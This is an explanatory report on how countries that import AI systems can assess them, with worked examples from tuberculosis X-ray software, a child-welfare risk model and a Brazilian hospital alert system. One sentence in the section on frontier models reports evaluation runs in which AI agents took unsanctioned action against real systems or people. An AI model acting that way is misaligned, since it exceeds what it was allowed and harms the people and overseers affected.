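# AI assurance in countries that import AI systems

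## What is AI assurance, and what changes when the system is imported?

AI assurance means assessing whether an AI system deserves trust for a given use and communicating the result to the people who will rely on it. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (Dias, 2026), a policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, applies the term to whole systems, the models inside them and their components. Assurance tools include audits, certification, risk assessments, benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attacks meant to make a system fail). The British government's definition, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), also includes communication, alongside measurement and evaluation. Communication matters because the person who relies on a test is rarely the person who ran it. The term "AI assurance" is unfamiliar in much of the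 world. Most of the practitioners Dias interviewed in Asia, Africa and Latin America said the same work usually goes by names such as "responsible AI" or "AI compliance".

The provider develops or markets a system, and the deployer uses it on its own clients, patients or citizens. An importing country is one where most of the AI systems in use come from developers abroad. Rich countries import AI systems too. *AI chest X-ray tool made available to radiologists* (Hughes, 2024) reported that six regional imaging networks in England had chosen a tool from the Australian company Annalise.ai for more than 40 NHS trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals. In June 2026 the government promised another £20 million to spread such tools by 2029 across the NHS, which takes over seven million chest X-rays a year, according to Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray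 tools across NHS*.

Assurance means the same thing when a system is imported, but companies and authorities outside the buyer's country hold most of the evidence and often the legal power to demand it.

### Tests, certificates and the bodies behind them

AI assurance takes much of its vocabulary from conformity assessment, which means demonstrating that a product, process, service, person or body meets specified requirements. Governments and firms have long used it for goods such as machinery and medical devices. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), is the reference for these terms. It defines a specified requirement as a stated need or expectation, so someone has to write down what an AI system that reads X-rays must do before anyone can certify it.

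Testing determines one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. A laboratory might test software that reads X-rays by running a thousand X-rays with known diagnoses through it and counting the errors. In an inspection, the inspector examines the thing and decides whether it meets the requirements, and may use professional judgement where the requirements are general. In an audit, the auditor gathers information and compares it with requirements fixed beforehand. An auditor could look at how a company controls changes to its software without running the software.

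Certification is a third party's statement that a product meets the requirements. When the provider makes that statement about its own product, it is called a declaration. Accreditation is formal confirmation that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in particular kinds of assessment. A buyer learns nothing directly about the X-ray software from a laboratory's accreditation.

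Two similar terms refer to later checks. In ISO/IEC usage, surveillance means that the assessor repeats its checks to keep the original statement valid. The body that issued a certificate can also suspend or withdraw it. In market surveillance, public authorities check products already on sale or in use, whether or not a certifier has assessed them.

None of these documents is a legal guarantee. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity provides no contractual or legal guarantee by itself, so a hospital that wants compensation when the software fails has to claim it under the contract or legislation.

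The vocabulary also sorts assessments by who carries them out:

- **First-party** assessment is the work of the provider, or of anyone acting for the provider and under its control. A consultant whom the provider hires to run an internal audit is still doing first-party work.
- **Second-party** assessment is the work of someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser, a government procurement office or a consumer group. ISO/IEC also put here the regulators who implement consumer-protection law.
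- **Third-party** assessment is the work of a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest either.

These labels describe an assessor's interests, not its skill. A large provider may have better test equipment than any independent laboratory. Independence here means freedom from another organisation's control, even if that organisation pays the assessor, and certifiers commonly work under contract to the companies they assess. A hospital or ministry that tests an imported system before paying for it is doing second-party work. The standard has terms for the statements that providers and certifiers issue, but none for the statement that such a buyer could issue after testing.

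Assurance depends on four kinds of institution. Standards bodies write the requirements and test methods through committees that include national members. Accreditation bodies confirm that laboratories and certifiers are competent. The laboratories and certifiers assess the products. Regulators decide which products need which kind of assessment before sale, and they (or a sister authority) carry out market surveillance. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes the European Union's version, in which private bodies verify products and a single public accreditation body in each country assesses and monitors them. Where the law requires an outside assessor, a notified body designated by a member state does the assessment.

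A hospital that accepts a certificate is trusting the certifier, the accreditation body that vouched for the certifier, and the state or market that gives the accreditation body its authority. When the system is imported, all three may be foreign.

### A hospital buys a chest X-ray reader

Suppose a public hospital with too few radiologists buys foreign software that checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis (TB). The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended this kind of software since 2021. The first three products covered by the recommendation came from Delft Imaging in the Netherlands, Lunit in South Korea and Qure.ai in India (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*). The software gives each X-ray an abnormality score. If the score is above the operating threshold, which somebody has to choose,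 the patient goes on to a sputum test.

The provider keeps the training data, which it gathered wherever it could get access to X-rays, and the hospital sees at most a description of them. In a draft specification, WHO (2024) asks companies that want it to vet their TB software to document the populations in the training data, the X-ray equipment and how experts labelled the images. The companies give this documentation to WHO, and a hospital buying on its own has no comparable right to it unless it negotiates one.

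Test results are more widely spread. The provider has all of its own, and its certifier and home regulator have seen some of them. WHO wants every relevant clinical study, with those led by the manufacturer clearly marked. A hospital normally gets whatever the provider puts into its bid. In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues followed ten English imaging networks through such purchases in 2024. Every supplier had already shown that it met national requirements on medical devices, data protection and cyber security, but each local panel still had to choose between four to nine bids. Some panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart, and several found that the volume of supporting documents, some of them too technical, made an informed decision harder. The bids also contained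 little that was specific to the buyer, and some diagrams of how the tool would connect to hospital computers did not match the computers the hospitals had described.

The model's location depends on the contract. The WHO lists several arrangements, including a hardware box, an offline laptop, a local server and a cloud service. With a cloud service, the hospital sends out the X-ray and gets back a score. With a laptop, the hospital has a working copy of the model and can run as many images through it as it likes, but this alone does not let the hospital examine the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) or retrain the model.

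The provider can also change the product. Codlin and colleagues note that makers regularly retrain their software on new data and release the new version under the same brand name. Makers of laboratory TB tests change their products less often and usually rename them when they do, as when Xpert MTB/RIF became Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra. If the software runs in the cloud, a new version can arrive without anyone at the hospital installing anything.

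The hospital does, however, have its own patients' X-rays, its own X-ray machines, the sputum results that show who had TB, and usually control of the threshold. A provider abroad needs these to find out how well its product works in that hospital.

### What the buyer has to establish

**The system delivered is the system that somebody assessed.** This is fairly easy to check for a machine with a serial number, but harder for software, because the brand name does little to identify the version. WHO asks manufacturers to identify the version they tested, which should match the version on release, and to justify any difference. A certificate from a regulator has to be for the same version as the one in the application. If a study used an earlier version, the manufacturer has to explain why the later changes do not undermine its results. The mode of delivery also matters, and WHO expects performance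 figures for both online and offline use.

Versions change fast enough for this to matter. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a repost of the WHO announcement, reports that all three products WHO assessed for its 2021 recommendation had newer versions by June 2025, when it approved six products based on new independent testing. Comparing version numbers takes a buyer very little effort, but the comparison is only as reliable as the provider's labelling.

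**It works on the local population.** A provider states the system's intended purpose, which covers the use, population and conditions it is meant for. WHO restricts TB software to digital X-rays of people aged 15 or over, so the evidence doesn't cover a hospital that uses it on younger children. Even within the intended purpose, accuracy depends on who the patients are. Codlin and colleagues tested Lunit's software on X-rays from Ho Chi Minh City and measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen person with TB higher than a randomly chosen person without it (0.5 is guesswork, 1 is perfect). The older of two versions reached 0.81 for people who had never had TB before, but only 0.67 for people with a past episode. An average over both groups would mislead a hospital in a district where old TB scars are common.

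This is why WHO wants test data from at least two of its world regions, with attention to age, sex, HIV, smoking, low body weight and previous TB. Even data from two regions may not represent the patients of a particular hospital. ISO/IEC's vocabulary distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a specific future use is plausible. An assessor abroad can verify that the software found 90% of TB cases in a past trial. Validating the claim that it will do the same at the hospital requires evidence about the hospital's own patients.

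**A software update can make an existing threshold unsuitable.** Codlin and colleagues ran two versions of Lunit's TB-detection software on X-rays from the same 2,708 people, all of whom had a sputum test result. At a threshold of 0.217, the older version flagged 90.4% of the people with TB and correctly cleared 45.8% of those without it. At the same threshold, the newer version flagged 96.4% of the people with TB but cleared only 23.1% of the others. A screening programme that installed the update without changing the threshold would have had to run 36.4% more sputum tests. The newer version's overall AUC was slightly higher, at 0.78 against 0.76, but it gave everyone higher scores. Once the researchers raised the threshold to 0.480, the two versions performed about equally. Most of these people had a sputum test because a radiologist had already found their X-ray suspicious, so the percentages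 would differ in routine screening, but both versions read the same images.

A certificate tied to one version stops covering the product when the provider replaces that version. Codlin and colleagues complain that developers offer little guidance on what changes between versions or how users should adjust. WHO asks applicants for a dated history of revisions and a maintenance plan, which would help if the buyer can see them. The local evidence can become outdated even without an update, for example when the hospital buys new X-ray machines or starts screening a different group of people.

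### Model, system and effects on people

Two people can say they have assessed "the AI" when one has examined the model and the other the whole system or its impact. In the hospital's case, the model is the trained network that turns an image into a score. The system is the model plus the threshold, the check for blurred images, the screen that staff read, the hardware and the instructions. The impact is what happens to patients and staff once the system is in use, such as how many people start treatment earlier and how many wait for a test they did not need.

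A good result for one of these does not carry over to the next. The newer Lunit version had a slightly better model, but with the old threshold the system would have overwhelmed the laboratory. Even a well-adjusted system may not help patients if no sputum tests are available. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), the value of these programmes depends on workflow and capacity for confirmatory testing as well as on accuracy. The methods also differ. Benchmarks suit a model, while Dias lists interviews and surveys with affected people among the ways to study impact.

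The distinction also affects who is responsible for what. Under the EU's definition, as Jacobs and colleagues give it, a provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, to put it on the market or into service under its own name. A local firm that builds a medical chatbot on a language model from abroad and sells it under its own brand is therefore the provider of the system, while another company controls the model. Even if the firm tests its chatbot thoroughly, it may be unable to answer a regulator's questions about the model's training data.

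How much of the work an importer can leave to others depends on what is being assessed. A foreign laboratory can test a model on a shared set of images and, if it uses the same version and settings, can partly test the system too. It cannot observe how the system affects patients in a hospital it has never dealt with. WHO divides the work in a similar way. Its specification covers safety and diagnostic accuracy, and leaves studies of clinical utility, meaning the benefit of the software in a given population or health service, to health ministries and TB programme managers.

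## How large is the capacity gap, and what causes it?

One way to measure the capacity gap is to count published independent audits and assessments of AI systems. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than twenty in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. For comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone, and a British government study in 2024 found 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK. Eticas, whose foundation published the count, sells AI audits to development banks and agencies, and the paper urges funders to require more audits.

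An audit here means a structured, independent assessment of a particular system that is in use or close to it. It has to examine the training data, the model's behaviour or the effects on people, and produce documented findings. Second-party and third-party work qualifies, but the provider's own tests, journalism, advocacy and reports on a country's readiness for AI do not. On the strictest definition, the total falls to between ten and fifteen audits. The cases include a hospital alert system in Brazil, a system that predicts teenage pregnancy in Argentina, and commercial face and speech recognition in India. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

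The true number is probably higher. The paper also mentions thirteen lighter assessments that Eticas carried out in Africa and Asia Pacific with the German development agency GIZ, and more than a dozen that GobLab, a Chilean university group, has published as short summaries. Those add up to more than twenty-five, so the headline figure can be right only if it counts each set as a single entry or leaves it out. The count also seems to omit medical research. Codlin and colleagues' test of TB software on X-rays from Ho Chi Minh City is a published study of a commercial product in Southeast Asia and seems to meet the definition, but the cases described in the paper include no clinical accuracy studies of this kind.

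The comparison figures also have limits. For most of the 234 algorithms, researchers could not find out whether anyone still uses them, so "twenty out of 234" is not an audit rate. The British figure counts firms, which can do a lot of work without publishing any of it, and only 84 of them specialise in AI assurance. Even a more generous count would leave very few published audits for five regions with most of the world's population.

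### Money, computers and staff

Public budgets for AI safety differ by a factor of ten or more. Dias, who interviewed 20 assurance practitioners for the Partnership on AI's February 2026 brief, collected these figures:

| Country or bloc | US$ million | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| India | about 2 | initial allocation for trust and safety |
| Brazil | about 7 | initial allocation for trust and safety |
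| Canada | 36.5 | AI safety institute, 2025 |
| European Union | 51 | AI safety institute, 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 65 | AI safety institute, 2025 |
| United States | 82 | AI safety institute, 2025 |

The categories do not match exactly, but Britain's institute received roughly thirty times India's allocation. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average safety institute's budget at only $10 million, which is hard to reconcile with Dias's numbers. The international network of safety institutes has eleven members, and the four in the table would bring the average budget above $21 million even if the other seven spent nothing. Chowdhury and Das (2026) report in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* that the EU's AI Office has about 140 staff.

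India and Brazil have money for AI. India's national AI mission has a budget of about $1.25 billion. Brazil's plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, but less than 0.5% of that, or at most about $21 million, is for oversight and governance.

Computing power is even more unequal. According to a study that Dias cites, the US has 75% of the world's GPU clusters (groups of the chips that train and run large models) and China has 15%. Only 33 countries host data centres that can train or run AI. Assessors elsewhere can rent GPUs from Google Cloud for about $500 to $64,000 a month, depending on the chips, which is more than many universities and charities can pay.

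How much this matters depends on the test. Running Stanford's HELM, a large set of tests for language models, on 30 models took about 19,500 hours of GPU time and $38,000 in access fees. A hospital checking an AI tool that reads X-rays for TB may need only a laptop and its own X-rays. Human work can cost more than computing. Evaluators adapting an American test of social bias for India had to check the questions by hand, hire people to judge whether they made sense locally, translate them into seven languages, check the translations and devise new measures before they could test any models.

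The evidence on staff is weaker. One of Dias's interviewees said that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the money and people to take on AI, but that is a broad claim from one person. Galdon Clavell and Magaard add that almost all the accreditation bodies and certifiers working with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how organisations manage AI, are in rich countries. In an anecdote from allAfrica's *Rwanda: From Policy to People* (2026), Carl Mabuka describes looking for someone in Kigali who could adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda, the national language, and finding two people, both fully booked for the year. Experienced auditors are scarce in rich countries too. In one survey of people who called themselves algorithm auditors, only 37% had ever taken part in an audit.

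### Offices that exist on paper

Rwanda's cabinet approved *The National AI Policy* (2023) in April 2023. The policy, from the Ministry of ICT and Innovation, recommended opening a Responsible AI Office inside the ministry within a year. The New Times, a Kigali newspaper, reported that the policy would cost $76.5 million over five years and that the government had found or budgeted at least $1.2 million of that when the cabinet approved it. Three years later the office had still not opened, according to Chowdhury and Das.

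Rwanda's cabinet approved a National AI Agency in June 2026. Its mandate includes ethics and safety, but the technology minister, Paula Ingabire, called it "Rwanda's central engine for AI implementation and ecosystem development" in The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency*. She listed five problems for it to solve, none of which was testing: slow implementation, and shortages of data, computing power, talent and investment. In October the president appointed officials to run its operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: National Ai Agency Gets New Leaders* (2026).

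Money for using AI arrived sooner. The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda’s AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025) reports that the Gates Foundation promised $7.5 million over three years for a hub in Rwanda that supports new AI applications, and that the hub's funding had more than doubled by October 2025.

The missing office's main tasks were to coordinate the policy, promote responsible AI and monitor progress, so opening it on time would not by itself have given Rwanda anyone who could test an imported system.

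Other countries have similar gaps. Ghana's strategy, launched in October 2023, also promised a Responsible AI Office, but the cabinet did not approve the strategy until February 2026. Indonesia's 2020 strategy called for an AI Ethics Council. Neither body existed in April 2026, according to Chowdhury and Das.

### What twenty governments require

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews laws, guidance, strategies and bills in places that host no developer of the most advanced models. The sample includes France, Japan and the EU itself, as well as Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. The study covers only rules aimed at general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. It excludes ordinary medical device law, which would cover an AI tool that reads chest X-rays.

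Many of these governments have built or promised testing capacity. Eleven of the twenty have a body mandated to evaluate AI. The European Commission has committed to fund more evaluation capacity by 2027, Canada plans to expand its institute, and Singapore's government has promised to test frontier models (the most capable ones) itself. Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, but neither has passed.

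Duties to test are much weaker. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation or verification across sixteen jurisdictions, but only six are in binding law. Two of the six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act (the paper's abstract counts only the EU's). Most of the 136 specify a kind of test but not the result needed to pass.

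Ninety of the provisions provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some offering a choice. "Self-assessment" here includes a deployer testing a system it has bought, which ISO/IEC would call second-party assessment and which might be what an importer wants. Since 43 of the provisions fall on deployers and 40 on providers, the figure of ninety doesn't mean ninety cases of developers assessing their own systems.

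Of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot order them to change anything. Schwab and colleagues conclude that outside the EU this is "a gap in authority rather than in capability". This reading of the legal texts is reasonable, but their data cannot show whether the bodies also lack capability, because they recorded each body's legal powers and not its staff, budget or technical skill.

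### Frontier models or systems in use?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard also argue that the safety institutes focus on the wrong thing. The institutes examine frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. But none, they say, is responsible for monitoring systems after deployment or measuring how those systems affect the people they score. Most of the countries in the audit count lack the other kinds of scrutiny that rich countries can rely on.

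Schwab and colleagues argue for testing models because a model acquires its capabilities in training, every system built on it inherits them, and a test of one application may not reveal them. For instance, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, and if it can, the images can appear wherever people use the model. They also cite Britain's institute, which in July 2026 reported nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

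This is a good answer for a clinic whose chatbot runs on a foreign language model. It doesn't help with a child-welfare score that a ministry calculates from its own records, or with a TB reader trained only on X-rays, because neither is built on a frontier model. So the complaint holds for much of what importing countries use, although other public bodies sometimes test applications. Dias reports that in 2025 a Singaporean regulator and the AI Verify Foundation paired 17 deployers with 16 testing specialists to try out methods on generative AI in actual use.

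### Why so little testing happens

Rwanda's policy seems to assume that **missing skills and infrastructure** cause the gap. Moses Mugisha writes in *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (allAfrica, 2026) that about 70% of the policy's substance concerns skills, on the reasoning that people have to understand AI before they can write rules for it. The published audits also fit this explanation, because they came from places where people already had the skills to do them. One came from an AI laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires and three from academic researchers in India.

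However, Eticas found problems worth fixing in all thirteen of its assessments with GIZ, using small teams and modest budgets, so the work is technically possible in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say it is cheap for them because they have already done several hundred audits and assessments. Their record shows that experienced auditors can do the job in Uganda or Rwanda, but not that either country has enough experienced auditors of its own.

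Galdon Clavell and Magaard instead blame **missing funding and demand**. In their view, capacity develops in response to demand that someone pays for, and each of their own engagements happened because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme chose to fund it. Developers who fixed every problem the assessors found got no certificate and no advantage in public purchasing. Similarly, one of Dias's interviewees says that the companies that buy assurance in developing countries are mostly those with clients abroad, and that they buy it because of rules such as the EU's AI Act.

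India and Brazil are the best evidence for this view, since both have technical experts and AI budgets in the billions but spend very little on checking AI systems. Kenya and Senegal are also a useful test. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) praises Kenya's billion-dollar budget and Senegal's costed plan but finds that both countries lack strong legal enforcement and public monitoring. A large AI budget evidently doesn't produce oversight on its own. This fits the Eticas argument if "funding" means money set aside for evaluation, though even that money may not be enough. Eticas delivered a paid audit of a national child-welfare system in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it have never released the report.

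The dispute over whether audit requirements or local capacity should come first is partly about timing. If funders demanded an audit of every system next year, most contracts would presumably go to firms in rich countries, where the experienced auditors are. Local firms would need several years of steady work to catch up. Galdon Clavell and Magaard accept that the capacity has to end up in the regions where the systems run, but they cite medicine as evidence that requirements work. In 2005, journal editors made registration a condition of publishing a clinical trial, and registrations tripled within two years. But registering a trial takes far less skill than auditing an AI system, so this example is weak evidence about how fast auditors would appear.

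**Weak state institutions** are the main cause of the gap according to Chowdhury and Das, both former civil servants in Bangladesh. The country's 2026 policy proposes seven regulatory bodies, and Chowdhury and Das expect one of these, a data governance authority, to open with about a dozen officials on loan from the technology ministry, most with no background in machine learning. They also cite an index of 40 countries in which middle-income countries score more than 40 percentage points below high-income ones on their ability to put regulation into practice. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call state capacity "the binding constraint", which is in tension with their argument about funding. But their examples mostly concern acting on a system's output, such as getting a landslide warning from a dashboard to a village, and a state that does this badly could still be able to hire an auditor.

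The EU also fell behind schedule, despite its money and established institutions. Deasey-Weinstein, in *When the framework doesn't fit*, notes that the EU set aside roughly €1 billion to implement its AI Act, yet only 8 of its 27 member states had designated single points of contact. The Cayman Islands, where Deasey-Weinstein works on AI policy, has 89,000 people and no AI regulator. Deasey-Weinstein wants existing bodies there, such as the financial regulator, to take on the role. Schwab and colleagues' data offer some support for this approach, since about four in five of the public bodies involved existed before they took on AI. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, tells the firms it licenses to get a yearly outside cybersecurity review of their AI suppliers, and a firm that ignores the guidance risks its licence. A welfare ministry usually has no supervisor with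 comparable power over it.

**Missing legal duties** would explain why audits are rare even where experts and money exist. Six of 136 provisions are binding, which is strong evidence that the duties are missing, at least for general-purpose AI. Some governments see regulation as a brake on adoption, and some may fear trade retaliation. But a duty alone can achieve little. New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring algorithms, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of covered employers published one. Other laws can make testing harder. Dias describes a research organisation in Kenya that had to use costly techniques to keep data on local devices while testing AI for safety, because data protection law ruled out simply anonymising the data.

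## What can an importer learn by testing a system it did not build?

An importer needs fairly little access to a foreign system to measure how well it works on the importer's own people, but much more to explain any errors found.

### Four levels of access

At the lowest level of access, the importer has only outcome records, which list what the system predicted for each person and what happened afterwards. Hospitals and ministries often hold these already and can use them to count missed cases and false alerts, overall and for each group, but they can't test how the system would handle a case that hasn't come up yet. The records can also mislead if staff acted on the predictions. When an alert brings a nurse in time and the patient survives, the record shows an alert and no death, which looks like a false alarm.

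A tester with access to a system's interface can choose the inputs. In the three academic audits that Galdon Clavell and Magaard count, researchers in India sent Indian faces and voices to commercial recognition services. Services that did well on Western benchmarks did much worse on these inputs. However, the provider can see the queries and change the model during the test, and it decides how much detail to return with each answer.

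Running a copy on the tester's own machine removes most of these problems. *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis* tested three commercial TB products offline on a server secured by the International Organization for Migration. FIND, a non-profit in Geneva that evaluates diagnostic tests, used a similar arrangement in *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening*. The companies installed their software on virtual machines that FIND controlled, and FIND locked the companies out before processing the images. A tester who can download the weights themselves, as with open-weight language models, can also retrain the model, look for abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed, and keep a copy that never changes. But the weights reveal little about the data used to train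 the model.

With full documentation and training data, the tester can see what the model learned to predict, which groups the developer left out and whether the reported accuracy came from a fair test. Even partial access can be useful. Sekara and co-authors (2024) used a freedom of information request to get part of a Danish algorithm that flags children at risk of maltreatment. They found serious flaws in its method, including information leakage, where a model gets information in development that it wouldn't have in real use. In Argentina, a University of Buenos Aires laboratory reconstructed a teenage pregnancy prediction system from its published methodology alone and found that the training data was contaminated. Authorities in the Indian state of Telangana refused Amnesty International access to a welfare system, so Amnesty published its method and human rights findings instead of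 a completed audit. Importers can negotiate access in the purchase contract, which a later section covers.

More access to the model doesn't make up for missing local data, and a local test may need a lot of it.

### How many cases a local test needs

Suppose the hospital from the first section wants to know its TB software's sensitivity, the share of people with TB whom it flags. It expects about 90% and wants to be within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of true cases is:

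n = 1.96² × 0.90 × (1 − 0.90) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138.3

Here 1.96 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.05 is the margin. The hospital therefore needs 139 people who have TB. If 1% of the people it screens have TB, it has to screen about 13,900 to find them, and all 13,900 need a sputum test, because otherwise the hospital wouldn't know about the cases the software missed.

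WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (2021), a toolkit for national TB programmes, rounds the same result down to 138. With that figure, the study needs a total of 27,600 people where TB prevalence is 0.5%, but 690 in a clinic where 20% of the patients have TB. WHO warns that this design may become too expensive where prevalence is below 1%.

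The number of cases needed also depends on the expected sensitivity. A margin of 5 points takes 246 cases if the expected sensitivity is 80%, and 384 if it is 50%. If a hospital plans for 90% and the software's sensitivity turns out to be 80%, the margin will be about 6.7 points instead of 5. With only 30 cases, the margin at 90% would be almost 11 points, which is too wide to tell good software from mediocre.

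To get an equally precise figure for a subgroup, a hospital needs 139 TB cases from that subgroup. If a tenth of the people with TB also have HIV, finding 139 people with both would take about 1,390 TB cases and, at 1% prevalence, 139,000 people. Few hospitals can test that many, so most local tests will give a decent overall figure but only rough figures for the groups most likely to have problems.

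### What an enriched sample saves

It is much cheaper to collect the cases separately. The hospital takes 139 X-rays from people it has already diagnosed and 139 from people whose sputum tests were negative, and runs all 278 through the software. Statisticians call this a case-control design, and the sample is "enriched" because half the people have TB instead of one in a hundred. *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) used this design to evaluate software for community screening in South Africa.

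The saving has two drawbacks. The first is that most people with a diagnosis in a clinic's files came in because they felt ill. Their TB tends to be more advanced and easier to see on an X-ray than that of someone who feels fine and is screened in a van, so the test will probably overstate how many cases the software finds in the van. WHO calls it very difficult to make such a sample fully representative.

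The other problem with an enriched sample is that it understates the share of alerts that are false. Suppose the software flags 90% of people with TB and clears 80% of those without. In the enriched sample, it flags about 125 people with TB and 28 without, so 82% of its alerts are correct. Among 10,000 people with 1% prevalence, it flags 90 with TB and 1,980 without, so only 4.3% of its alerts are correct, even though its sensitivity and the share of people it correctly clears are unchanged. An importer can recalculate the share of correct alerts using the local prevalence, but cannot correct by calculation for having tested the software on the wrong kind of patient.

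### A child-welfare model with an AUC of 0.94

Eticas audited a national child-welfare model in a Latin American country in 2019 and 2020, with broad access to the data. An international institution that had funded the system prompted the audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard first gave the main results of the unreleased report in 2026, without naming the country.

The model covers 3.9 million children and uses 280 variables from seven administrative sources, including census, school and criminal records. Every month it produces priority lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas, and it suggests an alert for children in the top 5% of estimated risk. The event it predicts affects about 3 children in 1,000.

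The reported AUC was 0.94, so the model would score a child who went on to have the event above one who didn't 94% of the time. But caseworkers get a list, and at the threshold for getting on the list the model found only 73% of the children it was supposed to find. For every 100,000 children, this works out as follows:

| | Event occurs | Event does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
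| Not flagged | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

The model misses 81 children and raises 4,781 false alerts. About one flagged child in 23 is a true case, which is nearly fifteen times the average rate. Whether the model is good enough depends on what an alert leads to, because an unnecessary offer of help does much less harm than an unnecessary investigation.

AUC doesn't depend on how common an event is, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard aren't quite right that the rarity of the event inflates the 0.94. The problem is that AUC leaves out the threshold and the prevalence, which both affect the numbers in the table. Still, they were right to recommend telling caseworkers the detection rate, because someone who hears "94% accurate" may wrongly assume that a child who isn't on the list is safe.

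Anyone with the scores and outcomes could have built that table. Access to the development data also showed that the model predicts entry into a protection programme that separates the child from the family, although officials described its output as a child's risk of having their rights violated. The developers chose programme entry as the target from five candidates because the model could predict it best. Many children who suffer serious harm never enter such a programme, for instance because it has no places or because no agency has heard of them. So some of the 4,781 "false" alerts may concern children in real danger, and some children in danger don't appear among the 300.

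The developers had also left out two groups from both training and testing: children aged 16 and 17, and children with no information about their parents. The system still scores these children every month, but the 73% doesn't cover them, and nobody knows the system's detection rate for them.

The audit found large differences in predicted risk between other groups. The model gave high-risk predictions to citizens at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children, many of whom lack a national identity number and so appear less in official records. Indigenous children got higher scores than others even though the developers had removed indigenous status from the data. The model used 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers. A difference in predictions may reflect a real difference in risk rather than an error. Determining which requires the detection rate for each group, which Eticas recommended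 calculating.

### Robot Laura's results by sex and age

Robot Laura is a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating, based on vital signs such as blood pressure and oxygen levels. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura* (2021) contains Eticas's full audit. The developer supplied 2,874 patient records from 2020 from one hospital in southern Brazil, with each patient's sex, age, score, prediction and outcome. The outcome was death or discharge. After leaving out seven patients under 18, the auditors got these results:

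| Group | Patients | Deaths | Deaths missed | Alerts | Alerts followed by death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 18–39 | 143 | 20 | 1 (5.0%) | 28 | 19 (67.9%) |
| Women 18–39 | 217 | 12 | 1 (8.3%) | 28 | 11 (39.3%) |
| Men 40–59 | 396 | 60 | 2 (3.3%) | 102 | 58 (56.9%) |
| Women 40–59 | 606 | 52 | 4 (7.7%) | 114 | 48 (42.1%) |
| Men 60+ | 807 | 155 | 9 (5.8%) | 290 | 146 (50.3%) |
| Women 60+ | 698 | 122 | 6 (4.9%) | 256 | 116 (45.3%) |

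Overall, the system raised 818 alerts, about two for every death. Alerting this often kept the number of missed deaths low, at 23 of 421.

The auditors concluded that Laura predicts less well for women aged 18 to 39, and they recommended warning staff that it underestimates these women's risk. The evidence is thin, because the 8.3% miss rate comes from one missed death out of twelve. Missing one more death would have raised the rate to almost 17%, and missing one fewer would have lowered it to zero.

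The other figure they relied on, the low share of correct alerts, doesn't show underestimation either. If anything, alerts for people who survive suggest that Laura overestimated their risk. The gap in that share between young men and young women mostly reflects their death rates, which were 14% for the men and 5.5% for the women. Among survivors, Laura wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of the young men (7.3%, or 9 of 123) and the young women (8.3%, or 17 of 205). The auditors also found that young women's scores matched actual death rates less well as the scores rose, but only 28 of these women scored above the threshold.

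The audit gives a useful overall picture of how Laura performs at one hospital and a reason to collect more data on younger women. It can't show how Laura performs in the other 39 or so centres that used it, partly because each hospital negotiates its own settings. The auditors call the alert threshold arbitrary and say it reflects how many alerts staff can handle more than a particular level of danger.

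### Why tuberculosis thresholds differ between places

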